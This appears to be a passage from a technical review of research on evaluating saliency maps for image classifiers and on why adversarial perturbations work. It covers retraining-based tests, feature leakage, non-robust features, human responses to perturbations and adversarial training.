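The success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may also be partly due to the shape of the regions they remove. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a network can guess a missing pixel from those around it, but it can't guess a larger missing part, such as a bird's head, in the same way. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) tested this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, using photographs of birds and two rankings that don't depend on the network. One removes random pixels and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total area.

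| Share removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The rectangle contains no more information about the network than the random pixels do, but it scores far better as an explanation on this test. Song's team then blurred existing maps. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but in 76 of 81 comparisons, covering three datasets and nine kinds of map, the blurred map scored better than the original. In ROAD, a later version of the test designed to reduce such distortions, blurring improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

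*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports the same effect for the method it proposes. On CIFAR-10, the method performed slightly worse than two others that produce smoother maps, and smoothing its maps closed the gap.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out another side effect of retraining. The new network can detect where pixels are missing. If the map traces the outline of a bird, the deleted region is shaped like a bird, and the network may recognise that shape.

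### Comparing the top pixels with the bottom pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, changed the test so that it directly addresses the assumption behind saliency maps, that larger derivatives mark more relevant pixels. They rank pixels by the size of the derivative, as a saliency map does, and compare the two ends of the ranking:

DiffROAR(k) = A(top k%) − A(bottom k%)

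Here A(top k%) is the test accuracy of a new network trained on images that keep only the k% of pixels with the largest derivatives, with the rest set to zero. A(bottom k%) is the same measure for the k% of pixels with the smallest derivatives. A random ranking scores zero on average. A positive score supports the assumption, and a negative score means that the pixels with the smallest derivatives are more useful than those with the largest.

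Shah's team used four datasets and averaged five runs for each score. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, a standard network with two hidden layers had a positive score at every k below 100%. On Fashion MNIST, the same type of network did no better than a random ranking for most values of k. A standard ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and a standard ResNet18 on ImageNet-10 (a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes) had negative scores with less than about 40% of the pixels kept. Robust models had positive scores on all four datasets, and stronger adversarial training raised them further. On SVHN, with 10% of the pixels kept, the robust models scored 10 to 30 percentage points above the standard one.

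Standard models don't score below zero with every architecture. With 20% of the pixels kept on CIFAR-10, a standard DenseNet121 scored about −5 points, but InceptionV3 scored about 2 and VGG11 about 1. The robust versions of all three scored about 15. The gap between standard and robust models is therefore much more consistent than the sign of the standard models' scores. The gap also remained when the team changed the retraining settings or used the gradient of the loss instead of the logit.

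DiffROAR still depends on retraining, so redundant pixels and the shape of the mask can affect it. If a robust model's gradient traces the outline of an apple, the remaining pixels form an apple, and the new network may identify the class from the outline alone. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on the assumption that the retrained networks learn the same features as the original. They therefore also ran tests on a dataset in which they knew which features the network had to use.

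### A digit and a meaningless patch

Each image in the BlockMNIST dataset consists of two blocks, one above the other, in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other always contains the same kind of square patch made of lines, which is unrelated to the class. Standard and robust models both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and setting the whole patch to zero changed almost none of their predictions.

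The gradient nevertheless highlighted both the patch and the digit in the standard models (a fully connected network and a ResNet18), but only the digit in the robust models.

Shah's team suspected that the digit's changing position was the cause. In other pictures the digit is where the patch is in this one, so the network has to be able to respond to a digit in either place. They tested this with a version of the dataset in which the digit was always on top. Standard networks trained on it had gradients that highlighted the digit and left the patch almost blank. The patch was the same as before, so its lines alone can't explain the earlier result. The team call the effect feature leakage: the gradient for one picture also marks the places where other pictures have their useful features.

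They also considered whether the gradient in the patch might be left over from the random starting weights. On the four real datasets, gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and uncorrelated with them. Leftover gradients are therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the map, but this result doesn't rule out smaller ones that may matter for adversarial examples.

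The gradient correctly measures the logit's sensitivity to the patch, because drawing part of a digit there would change the logit. Shah's team also tried occlusion, which covers small squares of the picture and records how the output changes, and this too highlighted the patch. The patch therefore affects the size of the logit, but almost never the predicted class. Since the network classifies the picture just as well without the patch, the map would mislead a reader who took it to show what the decision depended on.

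### Feature leakage in ten coordinates

Shah's team proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of this dataset. Each input consists of d blocks of numbers. The label y is 1 or −1. One block, chosen at random from the first half, contains y times a fixed pattern, and every block also contains a little noise, of size less than 1/(10d). The blocks in the second half never contain anything but noise. The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of infinitely many ReLU units. It states that there is a maximum-margin classifier, meaning one that makes the smallest margin on the data as large as possible for weights of a given total size, whose loss gradient satisfies

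size of the gradient in block j = c for every block in the first half, and 0 for every block in the second half

for every input, with the same pattern wherever the signal is. Earlier work by Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach shows that gradient descent leads to a maximum-margin classifier in this setting if it converges.

With ten blocks of one number each and no noise, the classifier is simple enough to write down. An input might be

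x = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), with label 1

Let s be the sum of the first five coordinates. Apart from a constant factor, the classifier in the proof is

f(x) = ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(1 − s)

For this input s = 1, so f = 2 − 0 = 2, and the prediction is correct. If the signal is −1, then f = −2. The network never needs to find out where the signal is, because adding up the five possible places is enough. For the same reason all five have the same derivative. The gradient is

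(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

if the program takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be 0, as is usual. (The second unit is exactly at its corner here. Just below s = 1 each of the five derivatives would be 2.) The gradient correctly dismisses the five useless coordinates, but it can't distinguish the third, which holds the signal, from four that are empty in this input.

Some accurate networks don't leak. One such network gives each of the five coordinates its own pair of units, ReLU(3xᵢ − 1) − ReLU(−3xᵢ − 1), and adds up the results. Both units are off when the coordinate is zero, so the gradient is 3 for the third coordinate and zero everywhere else. The task therefore doesn't force leakage, which is a property of the solution that training finds. In the team's experiments, the gradients of standard networks with 10,000 hidden units gave all five coordinates equal weight, as the theorem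 predicts, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the signal.

Multiplying the gradient by the input would fix the leak in this example, giving (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), which is exactly right. It would also work with the small amount of noise that the theorem allows, because the empty blocks would score at most about 1% as much as the signal.

But this only works because empty coordinates are recorded as 0. Suppose we add 1 to every coordinate and adjust the network's constants to match. The input becomes (1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), the gradient stays the same, and the product is (1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), so the leak is back. For an input with the label −1, the signal would be recorded as 0 and get a score of 0, while the four empty coordinates with a nonzero gradient would each get 1.

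BlockMNIST has a similar difficulty. The meaningless patch consists of bright lines, so multiplying the map by the pixel values removes the dark background but keeps the lines. Shah's team tested integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which take the input values into account. Both methods highlighted the patch, and in some pictures relevance propagation highlighted only the patch.

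It is reasonable to suspect that leakage explains the negative scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, because objects appear in different places in different photographs. But the theorem doesn't show this, and nobody can test it by fixing the position of every object in the photographs and repeating the experiment.

### Planted objects and unknown cues

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted cut-out objects, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of ten objects appears 1,000 times in each of ten kinds of scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the first network's accuracy to about 10%, which is chance, and slightly raised the second's, from 94.0% to 95.5%. The objects should therefore be much more important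 to the first network's predictions than to the second's.

Planting an object in the pictures gives a known answer without any retraining on damaged pictures. One score is the difference between the two networks' average map values on the object, which should be large. Another uses only the scene network and counts how often the area under the dog gets a lower value with the dog than with the original background. For a third, the researchers adjusted a dog's pixels until adding it barely changed the logits, then checked whether the map stayed the same too.

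Yang and Kim found that some methods wrongly emphasised unimportant objects more often than others, and that the methods ranked differently depending on the score used. According to Shah and colleagues, several of the more elaborate methods did worse in this respect than plain gradients.

A high value on the dog isn't always a mistake, though. The scene network was more confident without the dog in most pictures, so the dog did affect its output by lowering that confidence. A map of absolute derivatives can't distinguish an object that raises confidence in the answer from one that lowers it.

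The researchers in Yang and Kim's test know where to look, but someone auditing a medical classifier usually doesn't know what shortcut it may have learned. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation by planting misleading cues in training images and confirming that the resulting models relied on them. They then measured whether explanations would reveal the cue to a user who didn't know what it was. They tested saliency maps and similar attributions, methods that look for named concepts, and methods that find the most influential training examples.

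None of these methods was effective when the cue was unknown, and the results were worst for cues that people can't easily see, such as a slight blur of the background. It's hard to see how a map could do better with a blur, because even an accurate one would only highlight the background, and the user would still have to guess what about it mattered. The attribution methods also suggested that a model relied on a spurious cue when it didn't. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a model uses the background because a map highlights it, or that the model is sound because the map shows nothing suspicious.

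*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for this purpose. Its test compares explanations from models trained with a spurious cue with explanations from models trained without it. If these differ measurably, the explanations contain some information about the cue. But an auditor usually has only one model and no clean copy to compare it with, so they have to notice the problem by looking at that model's explanations.

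Shah and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which explanations gave people little help. In one, by Adebayo's team, participants failed to identify defective models from attribution maps and relied mainly on the models' predictions instead. In the other, a randomised trial by Eric Chu and colleagues, people who saw explanations alongside a model's predictions were no more accurate at the task than people who saw only the predictions.

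## Whether adversarial perturbations contain real features

An adversarial perturbation may add a faint pattern that real pictures of the target class also contain, or it may only exploit an accident in the network's weights. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) by using perturbations as training data. If the perturbations contain real patterns, a new network that learns those patterns should be able to classify ordinary photographs.

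### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas's team define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

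average of [ minimum over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

An invented example uses images with 3,072 input values, as in CIFAR-10, and a fixed pattern of plus and minus signs, one for each value. In one class, every value is on average 0.01 further in the direction of its sign, and in the other class 0.01 further in the opposite direction. All other differences between images add independent variation to each value, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single value predicts the class only 52% of the time, but the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its sign, predicts it 99.7% of the time. This sum, once rescaled, has a ρ of 0.94. An attacker who moves every value by 0.02 toward the other class's average changes ρ to −0.94. The altered image looks the same to a person, but it now contains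 the pattern of the other class.

Many small effects add up here, as in Goodfellow's linear explanation, but each of them also helps to predict the label.

### Training on relabelled images

The main experiment on CIFAR-10 had five steps:

1. Train a standard ResNet-50 on the ordinary training images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class one place along the list, so that cats become deer and horses become ships.
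3. Perturb the image with projected gradient descent until the network assigns it to the target class, keeping the L2 norm of the perturbation within 0.5.
4. Replace the image's label with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

The budget allows an average change of about 0.009 per value, or just over two of the 255 brightness steps. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. Ilyas's team also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes of animals. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test images, where guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

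| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed version is the harder test. With random labels, the visible shapes are almost useless for predicting the label, so the new network has little besides the perturbations to learn from. With fixed labels, every picture of a horse is labeled "ship", so the shape of a horse perfectly predicts the label during training. A network that learned this rule would be wrong on nearly every ordinary test image. Even so, the new network gave the right class for 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images and the shifted class for only 16.2%.

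The result was very different for perturbations made against a robust model, which seldom change that model's answer and so should contain little of the target class. A network trained on them, with each class always relabeled as the same other class (horses as ships, for example), gave the right class 5.8% of the time and the shifted class 65.5% of the time, so it had mainly learned the relabeling.

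The networks trained on relabelled images also scored 55% with random labels and 44% with fixed labels on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed labels, so the fixed-label result is real but varies considerably.

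### Other explanations for the result

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of several comments on the paper published in the online journal *Distill* in August 2019, proposed that the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features. The reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), explains how this could happen. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can change it by at most 0.1. Assigning new labels at random removes the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack then raises the feature by 0.1 in images newly labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in images newly labelled "dog". A network trained on these images can learn from this small correlation. Goh found that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the network's 88% accuracy when the new labels were random.

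With fixed labels, the same leak can't help the new network. A cat relabeled "dog" has a feature value of 0.9 instead of 1, which is still far on the cat side, so the network learns the wrong rule from that feature.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raised a different objection, that Ilyas's experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors. Wallace trained a network on unaltered images with entirely wrong labels, and it still learned to classify ordinary test images. For instance, a model that has learned that frogs often appear against green backgrounds may label a horse in a field as a frog. A second model trained on this mistake learns to associate green with frogs, which helps it classify real images.

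Engstrom and colleagues accept this description and argue that it supports their conclusion. The new network does learn from the first one, which was trained on correct labels. But if the perturbations exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned those quirks and failed on ordinary images. The experiments also worked when the new network had a different architecture, so the perturbations cannot simply be transmitting the first network's weights.

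Under the formal definition, a feature can be useful and non-robust even if the part an attack changes contains no information about the label. The experiment largely avoids this weakness. In the earlier example, f = a + 50b, where b is zero in every real image. If a is a visible property equal to the label, f is useful and non-robust, although b contains no information about the label. Setting b to −0.04 in an image with a = 1 changes f to −1, and the image is then relabeled −1. A new network trained on such images could learn to predict −1 from a negative b or from a = 1. On real images, the first rule never applies and the second is always wrong, so the network could do no better than chance. The network in the experiment reached 43.7% accuracy on ten classes, so it must have learned patterns that predict labels in real images.

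### A dataset made with a robust model

Ilyas's team also tried to build a training set without non-robust features. For each training image x, they began with a different image, chosen at random, and altered it until a robust model's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to x. In symbols, they solved

minimise over x′: ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂

where g(x) is the list of activations in that layer. The altered image x′ received the label of x. Because the starting image had nothing to do with this label, any property that the search left alone should be useless for predicting it. The team built a second dataset in the same way with a standard model, then trained new networks on both by ordinary training. The last two columns give the accuracy under attack with an L2 budget of 0.25 or 0.5.

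| Training | Ordinary images | Attack, 0.25 | Attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, on the robust model's dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, on the standard model's dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, so architecture and training method can't be the whole cause of adversarial vulnerability. Adversarial training still gives much higher accuracy, and Crawford's team found an even larger gap under a stronger attack. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, a network trained on such a dataset classified 2.0% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

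Crawford's team traced this gap to non-robust features that the new network had learned from the supposedly robust images. When they used the new network to build another dataset in the same way, its images resembled those made with a standard model. A training set can't guarantee that a network will compute a visible property robustly, because many functions of the pixels may fit the same images.

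### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The relabelling experiment shows that perturbations from an ordinary attack contain patterns that help to predict labels in real images. Sensitivity to a perturbation can therefore come from something the network learned about the data. However, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, produced some adversarial examples that do not work this way.

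Nakkiran trained a target network f and ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, with the same design but different random seeds. The attack then searched for a perturbation that fools only the target, by minimising

L(f, x + δ, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y)

Here t is the class the attacker wants and y is the true class. The first term pushes the target network towards predicting t, while the second keeps the other ten networks predicting y. Nakkiran checked whether the resulting adversarial examples transferred to a newly trained network, then used them to repeat the fixed relabelling experiment.

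| Attack | Fools the target | Transfers | Right class after relabelled training | Shifted class after relabelled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's adversarial examples fool the target network almost every time but hardly ever fool another network. A network trained on them learns to associate the visible shapes with the wrong labels. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 for L-infinity and 2.5 for L2, and the L2 budget was five times the one Ilyas's team used. Such examples might be harder to find within a budget as small as theirs.

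The second term in Nakkiran's formula may also strengthen patterns of the true class, which would make the wrong rule easier to learn in the fixed version. Crawford's team avoided this problem by also testing the attack with random labels, where patterns of the true class don't predict the new label. Accuracy was 11.3%, compared with 62.0% for ordinary perturbations and 10% for guessing. So these perturbations seem to contain almost nothing that helps classify real images.

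Nakkiran also constructed a task in which the data have no faint useful patterns. Every image is entirely black or entirely white, apart from a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as 1, a simple linear classifier can resist changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A ResNet18 trained on 10,000 such images was robust after one pass through them. After it had memorised the training set, including the wrong labels, changing each pixel by 0.01 reversed its answer on almost every test image. The network became this sensitive because it had fitted the wrong labels, using the noise to tell the mislabelled images from the rest.

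Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their original wording was easy to read that way because it called adversarial vulnerability "a direct result" of sensitivity to features that generalise. Their narrower claim is that removing accidental flaws won't be enough to make networks robust if they also use real but fragile patterns. Nakkiran's examples do not contradict this claim.

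Ilyas's team also pointed out that Nakkiran's result strengthens the connection between how well adversarial examples transfer to other networks and how well networks learn from them. The team had trained five architectures on relabelled adversarial images made with one ResNet-50. The architectures that learned best from these images were also the ones that, when trained normally, were most often fooled by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's examples fit this trend because they don't fool other networks, and networks trained on them don't learn to classify ordinary images.

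Perturbations that a network can learn from could be used to sabotage a training set. If someone took the images from the fixed relabelling experiment and gave each one its original label back, the images would look ordinary and be correctly labelled. But Nakkiran points out that a network trained on them should give the preceding class in the list 43.7% of the time, for example by labelling cats as birds.

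### How common the two mechanisms are

Crawford's team estimated how often ordinary attacks exploit real features. For each attacked network, they trained four more with the same design and different seeds, then measured how much a perturbation changed the average output of the four. They divided this change by the typical difference in average output between real images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the perturbation hardly affects the other networks, and a score of 1 means it changes their output as much as switching to a real image of the target class typically would.

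For a standard ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, 64% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 when the L-infinity budget was 1/255. The share fell to 40% at 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The team concludes that very small attacks often exploit weaknesses specific to one network, while larger ones mostly exploit features of the data.

The figures for small budgets may exaggerate the role of accidents. As in Szegedy's transfer tests, a perturbation just large enough to fool one network may hardly affect the others, even if it adds a little of a real pattern. A high score doesn't prove that the pattern is real, since all five networks share a design.

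The team also altered adversarial images with the kinds of random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target class 95% of the time. Examples made by Nakkiran's method returned to the class of the original image 86% of the time, so their effect depends on a much more exact arrangement of pixels.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the search for non-robust features from the usual photograph datasets to medical images, where a model might achieve good accuracy with patterns that no doctor would recognise. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which such features mislead standard models and robust models do better. A feature can correlate with the label across a dataset and still point to the wrong class in some images. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*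 (2026) suggests that adversarial training discards non-robust features partly because they interfere with other features, so they may also affect how networks store information.

### Networks trained by other methods

Useful features should perhaps help any network that learns from pictures, even one trained without labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* with three methods that don't use labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to respond similarly to two altered versions of the same picture. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise.

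Li's team used datasets built by matching a hidden layer, like the robust dataset above, rather than the relabelled adversarial images. They trained a network on each dataset with each of four methods, including ordinary supervised training, added a linear classifier trained on the labels, and measured accuracy on ordinary test images. They divided this accuracy by what the same method achieves when it learns from natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.79 for the robust dataset and 0.31 for the non-robust one. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ratio for the non-robust dataset was 0.65 with supervised training and 0.14 with a diffusion model. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one training method rather than real features.

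This conclusion depends on a demanding definition of "real", which requires a feature to help under every learning method. An image in the non-robust dataset still looks mostly like its starting image, which has nothing to do with its label. A method that doesn't use labels will learn the large visible shapes and is unlikely to keep a faint pattern, even if the pattern predicts the class in real photographs. The experiment shows that the usefulness of these patterns depends on what the network is trained to do, but not that they are absent from real data.

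Networks trained by different methods seem to learn different faint patterns. Li's team used a contrastive network to build a non-robust dataset, starting from random noise. Another contrastive network trained on this dataset reached 60% accuracy, while supervised training on the same images reached 19% and masked image modelling 10%.

Whether networks share weaknesses appears to depend more on what they learn to predict than on their architecture. Adversarial examples transferred well between a ResNet, a DenseNet and an Inception network that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNets. The form of the attack matters too. An attack based on the usual contrastive loss reduced a contrastive network's classification accuracy only from 79% to 70%, whereas a simpler attack that moved the image's activations away from their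 original values reduced it to 33%.

### Whether people respond to the same perturbations

Human judgements provide a test that doesn't depend on a shared architecture or training set. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone reported that people could often predict which label a network would give to a strange picture, such as one resembling television static. Dujmović and colleagues disputed this in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). They found that agreement between people and networks was weak, and that people seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial properties such as colour. When they controlled the choice of images and answers, agreement fell almost to chance. Many of the pictures also didn't resemble photographs with faint perturbations.

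In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested people on perturbed photographs. They showed 38 people each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations were made to fool ten networks at once and changed each colour value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. People could see the perturbations, but with unlimited time they would generally still give the original class.

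Any visible noise could cause mistakes in such a short time, so the team compared each perturbation with a copy of itself turned upside down. The copy has the same size and texture but hardly affects networks. People were less accurate with the real perturbation than with the copy in 22 of 35 cases for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage.

In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They chose the class the perturbation targeted more than half the time in all three groups, which a general loss of image quality can't explain. The perturbations in this condition were slightly larger, at 40 steps.

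*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives an effect size for what appears to be the same brief-viewing experiment. The error rate was higher with the real perturbation than with the upside-down copy, by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The standardised difference (Cohen's d) was 0.66, a medium-sized effect.

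Their new experiments used perturbations of 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps and let people look as long as they liked. Each of three experiments had about 390 participants, who saw two nearly identical versions of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In the most convincing experiment, one version was perturbed towards one wrong class and the other towards a different wrong class. For example, participants might be asked which of two versions of an omelette photograph looked more like a cat. When they were asked about the other class, their choices shifted towards the other version, so they weren't simply choosing the sharper or less distorted picture.

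Averaged over the four perturbation sizes, people chose the version that the networks favoured about 4 percentage points more often than chance in one experiment and about 6 points more often in the other two. Even a change of 2 steps had a detectable effect, with a Cohen's d of about 0.2. With a 2-step change in the experiment with two wrong classes, people agreed with the perturbation on 52% of trials. A network not used to make the perturbations agreed on 85.3%, about 18 times as far above chance.

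People therefore share a small part of the networks' sensitivity. This shared part probably reflects patterns in the appearance of real objects, since it is hard to explain by random starting weights or a common architecture. Perturbations made with self-attention networks, which compare distant parts of a picture directly, looked more like the target class to people than those made with convolutional networks. The self-attention perturbations also contained more edges, and people tended to prefer the perturbation with stronger edges.

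The effect on people appears only when the visible object doesn't determine the answer. When participants had to name the object in a single picture, they made few mistakes even with changes of 16 steps. The researchers had made the perturbations to fool several networks at once, which favours patterns that transfer between networks. Ordinary perturbations made to fool one network may contain less that people can respond to, and Nakkiran's examples, which were designed not to transfer, might have no such effect on people.

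## What changes when networks are trained to be less sensitive

Some of a network's steep slopes are left over from before training, and others reflect faint patterns that help it classify real images. Training the network to be less sensitive is one way to tell them apart, because accuracy should fall only if the training removes useful patterns. Researchers who tried this also found that the input gradients began to look like the objects in the pictures, and they have offered several explanations for the resemblance.

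### Penalising the gradient

The most direct method adds the squared length of the loss's input gradient to the training loss:

L(x) + λ‖∇L(x)‖₂²

Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun published this idea in 1992 under the name double backpropagation. One backward pass, from the loss to the pixels, gives the input gradient. The program squares the gradient's entries and adds them up, then runs a second backward pass through the whole calculation to find how each weight affects the total. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, report that this slightly more than doubled the time per training step.

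A network could reduce the penalty on correctly classified images without becoming more robust, by multiplying all its logits by a constant greater than 1. This makes the network more confident, which shrinks the loss gradient. With two classes and a margin of 4, doubling the logits makes the loss gradient about 27 times smaller, but every adversarial example still works.

Ross and Doshi-Velez found this kind of false robustness in defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network to copy another network's softened probabilities. The distilled networks were so confident that their loss gradients often rounded to zero. When this happened, the fast gradient sign method left the images unchanged, but adversarial examples made for other networks still fooled the distilled networks. The gradient penalty didn't produce false robustness in this way, because networks trained with it gave the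 wrong classes higher probabilities than ordinary networks did.

On three collections of small images of digits and letters, the penalised networks resisted adversarial examples made for other networks. Attacks aimed directly at them were more successful, and the resulting images also fooled all the other networks. In a pilot study, 11 people looked at digits that an attack had altered until a network gave a chosen wrong answer. They picked that wrong digit as the best label for 16.4% of the MNIST images made against a penalised network and 2.0% of those made against an ordinary one. For house numbers, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. The MNIST attack kept changing pixels until it succeeded, so a network that was harder to fool may have received larger changes, which would also make the digits look less like the originals.

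### Training on worst-case inputs

Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within a budget ε. For a small budget, the linear estimate makes this roughly the average of

L(x) + ε‖g‖*

where g is the input gradient of the loss and ‖g‖* is its dual norm. An L2 budget therefore penalises the length of the gradient, and an L-infinity budget penalises the sum of the absolute derivatives. The relation is only approximate at the budgets that engineers usually choose. Adversarial training then also punishes steep slopes elsewhere within the budget, which a penalty on the gradient at x can miss.

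In practice, the training program uses projected gradient descent to find a perturbation that gives a high loss, then updates the weights as if that perturbation were fixed. Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, but *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, justifies the shortcut with Danskin's theorem. By this theorem, at an exact maximum, the derivative of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights is the ordinary derivative with the perturbation held fixed. The theorem requires a continuously differentiable loss, which ReLU networks don't quite have, and the search finds only approximate maxima. Even so, the worst-case loss fell consistently during the team's training runs.

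### Gradients that look like objects

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, compared the loss gradients of standard and robust models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with broad classes. The standard models' gradients looked like noise, while the robust models' followed edges and other visible parts of the objects. The team only clipped and rescaled the gradients for display, judged the pictures by eye, and called these experiments exploratory.

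Robust and standard models also differed under attacks with budgets much larger than those used in training, up to 50 times as large for the ImageNet models. Images altered to fool a robust model often looked like members of another class, such as a different animal, while those altered to fool a standard model looked like noisy copies of the originals.

Tsipras and colleagues argue that a robust model must learn features closer to the ones people use, because it ignores small changes that people also ignore. But ignoring the same changes doesn't guarantee using the same features, since a constant function ignores every change and uses no features.

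A theorem about accuracy shows more precisely what a robust model gives up. In an artificial task, the label y is 1 or −1. The first input value equals y in 95% of examples and −y in the rest. Each of the other d input values is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1. If η is 3/√d, each of these d values is almost useless for predicting the label on its own, but their average predicts it with more than 99% accuracy. An attacker who can change every value by 2η can shift the mean of these d values to −ηy, the mean for the other class, without changing the first value.

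After the attack, a typical example has a strong value that points to y and weak values that point to −y. It looks exactly like a rare unaltered example of class −y whose strong value is wrong. Such examples make up 5% of the clean data, so a classifier with 99% accuracy can be wrong on at most a fifth of them. It must therefore misclassify at least four fifths of the typical attacked examples as −y. A classifier with an error rate of q on clean data has an accuracy of at most 19q under this attack, or 19% when q is 1%. A classifier that uses only the strong value is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

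The robust classifier's gradient is cleaner in this task because the classifier no longer uses the weak values, although they carry real information. The same may be true of photographs, but the theorem doesn't show that, because it assumes that no classifier can be both very accurate and robust.

### Distance from the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, propose a geometric explanation. Take a linear classifier that predicts one class when w·x is positive and another when it is negative. The distance from an image x to the boundary between the classes is

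|w·x| / ‖w‖₂ = ‖x‖₂ × |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient w. To move an image of fixed length further from the boundary, training has to turn the gradient towards the image or towards its negative. The team call the left-hand side the alignment. Its numerator is the absolute value of the sum of all the gradient-times-input scores.

A similar identity holds for ReLU networks without biases if w is the gradient of the difference between the top two logits and the distance is the linear estimate. Biases add a term that can weaken the connection.

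However, this identity requires only a slight resemblance. Suppose a photograph has 150,000 input values with a typical size of 0.25, so its length is about 97. If the boundary is 3 away, which would make the classification fairly robust, cos θ is only about 0.03 and the angle between the gradient and the image is about 88 degrees. A gradient nearly perpendicular to the image need not look like it, so the identity can't by itself explain why people recognise objects in the maps.

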